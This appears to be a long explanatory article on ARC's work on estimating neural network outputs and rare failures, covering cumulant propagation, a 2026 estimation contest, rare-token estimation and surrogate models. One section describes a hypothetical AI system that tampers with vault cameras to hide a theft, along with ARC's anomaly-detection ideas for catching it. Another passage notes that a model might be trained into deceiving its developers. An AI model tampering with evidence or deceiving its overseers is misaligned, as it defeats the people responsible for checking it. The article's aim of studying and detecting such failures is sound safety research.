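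The method is exact with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), because the first pre-activations follow bell curves exactly. Errors appear in the next layer. Suppose a third unit adds the ReLU outputs of the two units above. The sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, with an average of 0.80. But a bell curve with the same mean and variance would sometimes be negative, and replacing its negative values with zero raises its average to 0.92. Tracking third cumulants corrects part of this error. A wider layer also helps, because a sum of 256 terms with positive and negative weights is much closer to a bell curve than a sum of two.

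### Error and cost

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error is O(1/nᴷ), meaning at most a fixed multiple of 1/nᴷ as n grows. Each extra order divides the error by about n but also multiplies the number of operations by about n, because there are nᴷ cumulants of order K and each takes about n operations to update. The table gives the main term in the number of operations for a ReLU network with L hidden layers. The compact version stores the highest-order cumulants as combinations of smaller arrays, which changes the number of operations but not the estimate.

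| K | Tracks | Squared error | Operations, basic | Operations, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means, average variance | 1/n | 4n²L | same |
| 2 | means, variances, covariances | 1/n² | 7n³L | same |
| 3 | also third-order cumulants | 1/n³ | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | also fourth-order cumulants | 1/n⁴ | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

To reach a squared error of about ε², we choose the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since K − 1 would be too small, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε². Multiplying both sides by n² shows that the basic version's running time, about nᴷ⁺¹, is less than n²/ε². This gives the first theorem, which states that the method achieves a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.

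The compact version saves a factor of n whenever K is at least 3. The second theorem therefore improves the time to O(n/ε²), but only for fairly accurate estimates, where ε² is O(1/n²). Sampling takes n times as long, so for any fixed depth the method is faster once the network is wide enough.

The error guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not limit the error for any particular network. The proofs also require the activation function to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend them to general activation functions. The constants hidden in the O depend on the number of layers, L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Sampling's relative error does not grow with depth, so the method should compare less well with sampling on deeper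 networks.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested networks with up to 256 units per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using ReLU, which their theorems do not cover. To find the true averages, they ran the networks on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion. They then compared each version of the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations. At width 256:

- With 2 hidden layers, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000.
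- With 4 hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of around 10 to 100.
- With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

These factors compare squared errors, so in the first case sampling would need about 1,000 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for two other activation functions were similar. In deep networks, the error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, as conjectured. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

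The operation counts make the method look somewhat more efficient than it is in Wu and colleagues' code, because they leave out repeated work that a better implementation would avoid. When Wu and colleagues measured running time on graphics processors, the method still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but its performance relative to sampling was generally worse than by operation count. They attribute this largely to a small share of the operations, which their code carries out inefficiently.

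### Rare outputs of random networks

The largest gains over sampling came in estimating small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of four hidden layers with a rule that returns 1 if the pre-activation is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the pre-activation exceeds 3. They used the compact K = 3 version, which took about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

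When the true probability is below about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than always guessing zero, because the few times it finds an instance, it greatly overestimates the probability. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times smaller. Sampling would need more than six million runs to do the same. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, no method tested was much better than guessing zero.

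One alternative was to estimate the mean and variance of the last pre-activation by sampling, then compute the probability from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. This did worse because it ignores skew, which strongly affects how often a value lands far from the mean. Adding a sampled estimate of the third cumulant helped, but computing that cumulant from the weights helped more.

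Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs, possibly because the guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

### Products of random factors

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods outside neural networks, to averages of products of many random factors. One such average is the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula made of random clauses. Each clause contributes a factor that is 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, so the product is 1 only when the assignment satisfies them all. Multiplying everything out exactly would become unmanageable, so the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies after each step, keeping whatever is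 most likely to matter given the kind of factors still to come. Cumulant propagation similarly alternates between calculating and simplifying. For random formulas, and for the volume of the region where several random half-spaces overlap, the estimates match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. For the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s, they are worse than sampling by more than logarithmic factors.

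### A contest on deeper networks

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026, with more than $150,000 in prizes, to find better estimation methods for random ReLU networks. Entrants submit a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average output of every unit in the last layer. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

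The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide and 8 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth to 32 layers. Each estimate could use up to 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run the network about 65,000 times. An entry's score on a network, where lower is better, is its squared error multiplied by the share of this budget it uses. The share has a minimum value so that inaccurate entries don't win by using very few operations.

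The organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the strongest phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling. Several entrants published their results, and one of them compared the techniques in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey on the contest forum.

One entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes refining sampling by pairing each random input with its negative and adjusting the whole batch so that its averages match those of the true distribution. Another refinement uses the fact that doubling an input to these networks doubles every output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048 that cover the sphere very evenly. Purely analytic entries did much worse,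 including one by Team Puffi based on Wu and colleagues' method (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). The scores below are public leaderboard results as reported by the entrants.

| Phase 1 method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation (K = 2), the organisers' example | 66 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Sampling with paired and adjusted inputs | 2.9 |
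| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 |

The last entry combines both approaches. It runs the network on evenly spread directions, compares the results at layer 9 with an analytic estimate of that layer, and uses the difference to correct the final averages. An August update to *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that this correction reduced the squared error by about 18 percent in Team Puffi's tests. The update also reports that two entries with errors lower than any published technique could explain lost their places at the top of the leaderboard in a final rescoring.

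The survey also collects entrants' explanations of why the analytic methods failed. One entrant found that errors in the estimated means don't fade from layer to layer, so they build up over 32 layers. The same entrant found that the benefit of the organisers' K = 3 method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, while the K = 4 version ran out of memory. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry kept the third-order cumulants and approximated the fourth-order ones with a few recurring patterns. Its error was 77 percent lower than that of the K = 3 method, but still about eight times that of evenly spread directions on the same networks.

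These results do not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists. But nobody has yet published one that matches refined sampling at this depth, and Wu and colleagues list matching even plain sampling in very deep networks as an open problem.

### Wider networks and a different result

*Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, by another entrant, measures how width and depth affect the comparison. It reports the squared error of an analytic method divided by that of matched plain sampling, so a number below 1 means the analytic method did better. The figures are medians over many random networks.

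| Layers | 64 units wide | 256 units wide | 1,024 units wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the phase 1 size of 256 by 32, the two methods performed about equally well, although refined sampling would have done better. At 1,024 by 16, the analytic method's error was about an eighth of sampling's. The organisers chose that size for phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They also raised the budget to 2⁴¹ operations, which is again enough for about 65,000 plain runs.

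Wu and colleagues conjecture an error of (L/n)ᴷ, which for K = 3 is (32/256)³ = 1/512 in phase 1 and (16/1,024)³ = 1/262,144 in phase 2. With 65,000 runs, sampling's squared error is 1/65,000 of the variance of a single run. Ignoring the unknown constants, cumulant propagation should be clearly less accurate than sampling in phase 1 and more accurate in phase 2, if it fits within the budget.

As published, the compact K = 3 version needs 3.7 times the phase 2 budget. *Everything we tried*, by the entrant 504aldo, explains how to reduce the computation. Each layer's activation function adds skew, and the estimator must carry that contribution through all later layers. Leaving out even one contribution made the error about four times larger. But contributions become simpler as they pass through more layers, so the program can store the older ones in compressed form. 504aldo also found that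 the most useful part of the fourth-order cumulants was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Adding this part halved the error with almost no extra computation.

On the public leaderboard, this entry had a squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and used a quarter of the budget, for a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo gives the score for pure sampling as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times worse. Part of the difference comes from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which could also speed up sampling. An earlier version without this method scored 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, still about 150 times better than sampling. Claude wrote all of the entry's code under 504aldo's direction.

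504aldo fitted the entry's constants for the fourth-order cumulants to eight public networks and assumed they would work for others, so the entry is not purely mechanistic. The contest has a separate prize for algorithmic ideas, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* list fine-tuned constants among the features ARC is less interested in.

In September, 504aldo ranked about tenth. The leaders had slightly smaller errors and used only about 15 percent of the budget, but they had not published their methods, so it was unclear whether the methods were mechanistic. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. For the final ranking, AIcrowd re-runs each team's chosen entry on networks that no entrant has seen. An entrant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers appear not to have published a final ranking by early December, so the evidence for phase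 2 consists of the public leaderboard and the entrants' own measurements.

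## Trained networks and rare failures

Nearly all of ARC's published results concern networks with random weights, but developers need estimates for trained ones. The methods do not carry over, because training selects the weights. Suppose an estimator ignores 10,000 terms of size 0.001. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the error is about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, but if training has given them all the same sign, the error is 10. A guarantee about the average error over random weights doesn't rule this out, because trained weights make up a tiny share of all possible weights.

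Training can also produce differences that means and covariances don't capture. Let a, b and c be independent draws from a standard bell curve. Both ab + bc + ca and ab + bc − ca have mean 0 and variance 3, but the first exceeds 5 about 1.6 percent of the time and the second only about 0.4 percent. Their third-order cumulants are 6 and −6, so cumulant propagation could distinguish them by tracking third-order terms. But as ARC points out, when the weights can take any values, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, and each further order takes much more computation to track.

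### An explanation built during training

A trained network has a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator has to find and use it, as Hilton explains in *Low probability estimation* (2025). ARC proposes giving the estimator advice, a formal description of one particular network's structure. Only a program needs to read this advice, which can be as long as the list of weights and may be just as incomprehensible to people.

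ARC gives an example of how advice could reduce the number of runs an estimator needs. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent events coincide, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the advice identifies the three events and says they are independent, the estimator can roughly estimate each chance from about a million runs and multiply the results, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ after about three million runs. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find a single failure.

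The advice could also contain the answer, which would make the principle trivial. ARC prevents this by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and asking for the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own answer, and the advice can't contain them all because its length is limited to a fixed multiple of the network's length.

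The general matching sampling principle holds that suitable advice exists, but gives no way to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" form of the principle. Let T be a training program that turns a random seed into a set of weights. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining program E that turns the same seed into advice in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time, and that with this advice a mechanistic estimator can match sampling for the same compute, on average over seeds and contexts.

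The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of training data, so E can follow T step by step and record structure as it forms. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the computation needed for training. ARC considers the extra computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

For a successor system, heuristic estimation would replace only some of the runs. Developers would still have to train the system, which involves running it on a vast number of inputs. The advice could help them predict what a finished successor will do in use, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to train one.

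The estimator also has to accept the advice without checking it. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can record that this happened, but the high average has no structural cause that an estimator could verify. ARC accepts this because the error guarantee already covers the whole procedure, on average over seeds. Checking the advice would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

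### Why finished weights may not be enough

ARC wants to follow training because a network's finished weights could make it hard to tell what they compute. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. Michael Winer of ARC concludes that standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone scrambled a network's weights this way. Someone who had recorded the structure as it formed might still be able to explain the network.

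This argument doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles anything. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, has pointed out that it also leads to a practical problem. If a company is only refining a base model it trained earlier, and nobody built an explanation during that training, the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

It is also unclear what form the advice should take. Winer considers AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program with the rules, the learning method and a random seed could reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the whole training. Longer programs might reproduce them faster, so the advice could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Winer calls this part of ARC's work half-baked and writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that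 continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### A trained second layer

In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random, and only the weights leading out of it are trained, using gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections. The estimator has to do as well as sampling for every possible set of trained weights, on average over the random ones.

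ARC's approach has four steps:

1. Approximate the output before its activation function by a polynomial in the inputs.
2. Store the polynomial's coefficients in arrays, one for each degree.
3. Calculate the output's mean, variance and higher cumulants from the arrays.
4. Use the cumulants to estimate the average after the activation function.

For ab + bc + ca, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The third cumulant is six times the product of the three coefficients, so reversing the sign of one coefficient changes it from 6 to −6.

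The estimator receives the arrays as advice. They fit within the length limit if there are fewer sampling runs to match than hidden units, and ARC believes that a program could learn them while gradient descent runs. Step 3 is the unsolved part because in general each cumulant is an infinite sum over the ways of combining the arrays. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it needs a quick way to recognise combinations that contribute little to the sum, and ARC was still working on one. ARC also warned that a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice because the algorithm is likely to be complicated.

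In Matolcsi's last months at ARC, the team also studied very small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and tried to deduce how often they were right. The task has an exact definition, so a network's accuracy on it is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the outside world. Matolcsi wrote that a single method that explained several such networks on different tasks would be a very impressive surprise.

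### Rare outputs in small language models

Before ARC concentrated on random networks, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate rare outputs in trained language models. Their 2024 study used transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. They wanted to know how often a model would score a given token highest as the next token when the input was a string of random tokens.

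Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including Spanish words and fragments of Python code. For each kind, they picked up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured these probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs. The estimators could use only about 65,000 runs per target, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

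They compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the target token is more common, and then corrects for the change. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as the original distribution would, an appearance of the target token on that input counts as only 1/1,000 of an appearance. One version, ITGIS, adjusts the probability of each input token separately, based on how much that token tends to raise the target's score. Another, MHIS, moves from input to input by replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

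Activation extrapolation instead records the network's internal values just before the output, and uses them to estimate the chance of outputs that never occurred in the sample. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 records into about four billion artificial ones. Sorting lets QLD count how many of these produce the target output without checking each one. A simpler version, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

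The table shows Wu and Hilton's average loss over the eight kinds of input, where lower is better. The loss depends only on the ratio between the true chance and the estimate. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The best possible constant guess represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
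| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling outperformed the other methods at every model size. MHIS did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its loss fell but levelled off above importance sampling's, so QLD's main weakness was the assumption that the two parts were independent.

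Importance sampling is not mechanistic, because it assumes that the successes it finds are representative of those it misses, without identifying what causes them. Hilton counts it as random sampling for a slightly different problem. It also fails if it finds no successes. For example, if a network computes a cryptographic hash, it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, yet treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. QLD doesn't need to find a success, but it breaks ARC's rule in another way, by assuming that the internal values it has recorded are typical of the rest.

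ARC then turned to random networks and cumulant propagation, while others continued with the language models. In 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on the same models. This method splits a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give an overall chance of 10⁻⁹. GA-AMLS fits a distribution to the network's recorded internal values and draws simulated values from it. At each stage it keeps the values closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies.

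Parulekar and Liu also designed a loss that allows estimates of zero and used it to score each method's unadjusted estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is undefined at zero, so they had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be known in practice. When the new loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS, because QLD tends to overestimate. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their 2024 lead may have depended partly on the adjustment.

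GA-AMLS has its own source of error, since some of the internal values it simulates may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu treat its estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as guarantees. The smallest true chances are also uncertain, because a chance of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from about four successes in four billion runs. A single token after random input is also much simpler than the failures that worry developers. For complete responses, Parulekar and Liu point to 2026 work by Rico Angell and colleagues, which uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

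### Facts that a network cannot explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a powerful model and then train the model to reduce it. When Matolcsi left ARC, he believed this plan had almost no chance of working, and he explained why in three posts in 2025. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

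Matolcsi worried most about finding explanations. Under the no-coincidence principle, a surprising regularity in a computation should have a reason. But a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain no further reason. An explanation therefore has to include some facts of this kind as assumptions. If it also included "the model behaves well when asked to" as an assumption, it would be useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts could be assumed.

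A program that explains a model could also waste its effort. Suppose the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that scored explanations by how many facts they unify might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. If the model can search the internet or run code, a full explanation of its success also has to cover those tools.

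Mark Xu, who wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence with Christiano and Neyman, replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody has to specify which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from general rules, because gradient descent finds a division that reduces prediction error. Optimising explanations for a suitable score might work the same way. One objection was that training only has to produce good predictions, while an explaining program must also account for any deception in the model, even when that doesn't improve the predictions.

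Hilton suggested a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. This would probably be useful even if the full plan failed. After further discussion, Hilton agreed that ARC couldn't avoid the problem of facts about the world in any realistic application, because realistic models learn from real data, but expected the problem to be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

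Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about the data as given, preferably the simplest ones. It had earlier been willing to accept some facts about pure computations without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good explanation would not start from it. Christiano also no longer thinks that the explaining program needs to decide which details to attend to. One explanation, about as long as the list of weights, should cover all the learned structure, and the estimator would calculate the rest.

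This sets a clearer boundary than ARC had in 2025 and is easier to test, since a single trained network that could not be explained would count against it. It doesn't yet include a method for finding the explanations.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

An explanation might also reveal when a model gets a good result in a bad way. In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and during training the cameras always show the diamond because it is there. Later the system might let someone steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped to detect this by comparing the reason for each good result with the usual reason during training.

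Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* objects that harmless events can be just as unusual. If a thief attacks with a new technology and the system defends the diamond with the same technology, the diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a thief used a different kind of drill.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the inconsistencies that half-finished tampering leaves. Suppose one could predict what the cameras would show if the system carried out only some of its planned actions. If the system is honest, the cameras would agree even though the diamond might disappear, whereas if it is tampering, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty vault.

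Matolcsi raised several problems with this test. A plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to try one by one, though a clever search might not need to try them all. A system that hires people to do the tampering might leave no half-finished version to find. If a thief is attacking the cameras while an honest system defends them, removing half of the system's actions leaves some cameras undefended. The pictures then disagree, and the test flags the honest system. ARC had no solution to this last problem in 2025.

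ARC also considered an easier case, in which developers have a trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one, and want to predict, without running the slow one, when the two will disagree. Matolcsi doubted that even this was feasible. A program that searches every possible continuation of a chess game often chooses the same move as a strong chess network, but their calculations have so little in common that it is hard to see how to match them up.

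By 2026, ARC had mostly set aside anomaly detection. Winer writes for ARC that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano concedes that ARC's methods don't guarantee that an AI system built by an aligned system will itself be aligned. They would only give the aligned system the same help that they give human researchers.

### Failures on extremely rare inputs

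Even a perfect estimator would need to know which inputs to average over. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical model that fails only when a prompt has three unusual properties at once, each of which appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the chance is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The failure probability depends on what prompts people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about those prompts.

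Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples and using mechanistic methods only for the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and might have shaped it to deceive them. Nobody has optimised the world's data in that way, so it is safer to assume that unseen data resembles the data already seen. ARC had spent very little time on this problem.

Developers can also search for an input distribution on which the estimated chance of failure is relatively high, then train the model to reduce it. Hilton explains that they could randomise the details they are unsure about, so that at least some of the resulting inputs would cause the failure. They could then use the estimator to detect this from the model's structure, without having to find one of those inputs.

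This doesn't help if a model fails only on inputs so rare that any distribution written in advance gives them a negligible probability. The correct estimate would then be negligible too, and training the model to reduce it would have almost no effect. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem and believed solving it would require more sophisticated methods, but had not proposed any.

Matolcsi's most basic doubt is whether anyone could make such estimates. Suppose ChatGPT receives ten random English words, and the task is to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in a particular threat. It could produce such a response in a huge number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. ARC's usual reply was that the estimate only had to be as good as what the model itself "knows". After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't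 say exactly what that meant.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in August said its plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and usually explained them by hand, so gradient descent could perhaps find explanations for the patterns it has found. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than one half.

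Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real data and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

No existing method can explain a large trained model well enough to predict even a common result. Christiano gives the example of predicting how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated maths problems. Nobody can deduce this rate from the model's weights, so the only way to learn it is to run the model.

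## Predictors trained on a system's past outputs

People can sometimes use a record of a system's past outputs to predict what it will do next, even if they can't analyse its weights or code. For example, engineers train models called surrogates on such records. A surrogate takes less compute to run than the original system, and it predicts the system's next output without explaining why the system behaves as it does.

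### When a surrogate pays for itself

Engineers build and use a surrogate in three steps:

1. They run the expensive system on R inputs and record each input with its output.
2. They fit a cheap model, often a neural network, by adjusting it until its predictions come close to the recorded outputs.
3. They query the cheap model on Q new inputs instead of running the system.

Let C be the cost of a real run, T the cost of training and c the cost of a query. Preparation costs R·C + T and each query then saves C − c, so the surrogate is cheaper beyond this break-even point:

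Q > (R·C + T) / (C − c)

In the earlier example, with ten-hour simulation runs, 200 training runs and one-minute queries, the predictor breaks even at the 202nd query if fitting it takes 10 hours.

A surrogate can't save compute if a query takes as much compute as a real run. Even if queries take less, the number of queries (Q) must exceed the number of training runs (R), because producing the training data already takes as much compute as R real runs. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) gives the example of physics surrogates trained on 1,000 simulations, which cannot break even before about 1,000 queries, however fast they are.

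Measured break-even points vary widely. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) reports 917 and 781 runs for two test problems, in which a real run takes 14 and 36 seconds. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025) reports about 15,893 runs for the contact area between two rough surfaces. Almost all of the time needed to build that predictor is spent generating training data, since fitting the model takes less time than one real run.

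Such figures can still overstate the surrogate's advantage. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) compares a surrogate with a coarser simulation that makes errors of the same size, because anyone willing to accept those errors could run that simulation instead. If a one-hour simulation were as accurate as the surrogate in the example above, each query would save only an hour, and the break-even point would rise from 202 to about 2,044 queries. Development work is also easy to leave out. The count in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) covers reproducing the final surrogate but not designing it.

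Engineers usually get a surrogate's error guarantee by keeping some recorded runs out of the training data and comparing the surrogate's predictions with them. If 30 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3 percent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. This guarantee covers only the average over inputs drawn in the same way as the test cases, and it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The test runs also add to the computation needed to prepare the surrogate.

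### Chess without search

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates a position by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict its ratings without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on one processor.

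The largest network has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a possible move, and predicts which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimated chance of winning falls into. To play a game, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance. Memorisation can't explain the results on chess puzzles, because only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

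Ruoss and colleagues had the network play other programs in a tournament and gave each program 10,000 puzzles. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero both learned by self-play and normally use their networks to guide a search.

| Player | Searches | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
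| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It finished 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. The usual rating formula gives a player that far behind an expected score of about 9 percent. A game takes dozens of moves and one mistake can lose it, so the network can be right about most positions and still lose most games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without searching.

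Some of the network's mistakes came from information missing from its training data. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced win as a 100 percent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network couldn't tell a quick win from a slow one, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. They let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it could not detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw.

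Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out how much of a search a network can imitate in one pass, not to save computing. The network would have to replace more than 15.3 billion Stockfish ratings before it saved any computing, and they call it too slow for computer chess tournaments that limit computing. They could not tell whether a larger network would close the remaining gap.

### Language models that predict what a program prints

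A general language model can attempt a prediction even when nobody has recorded any of the program's outputs, because it has learned from a vast amount of other code and reads the program and its input as text. Meta's Code World Model was also trained on step-by-step records of programs running. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that the model predicts 85 percent of outputs correctly on CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

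Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, set a harder test with 400 cases from 371 longer programs. The models could not run code or use other tools. In each case, they had to predict the program's output on two inputs, one giving a short run and the other a longer run. They also had to predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high or to its lowest setting.

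| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, lowest | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, lowest | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

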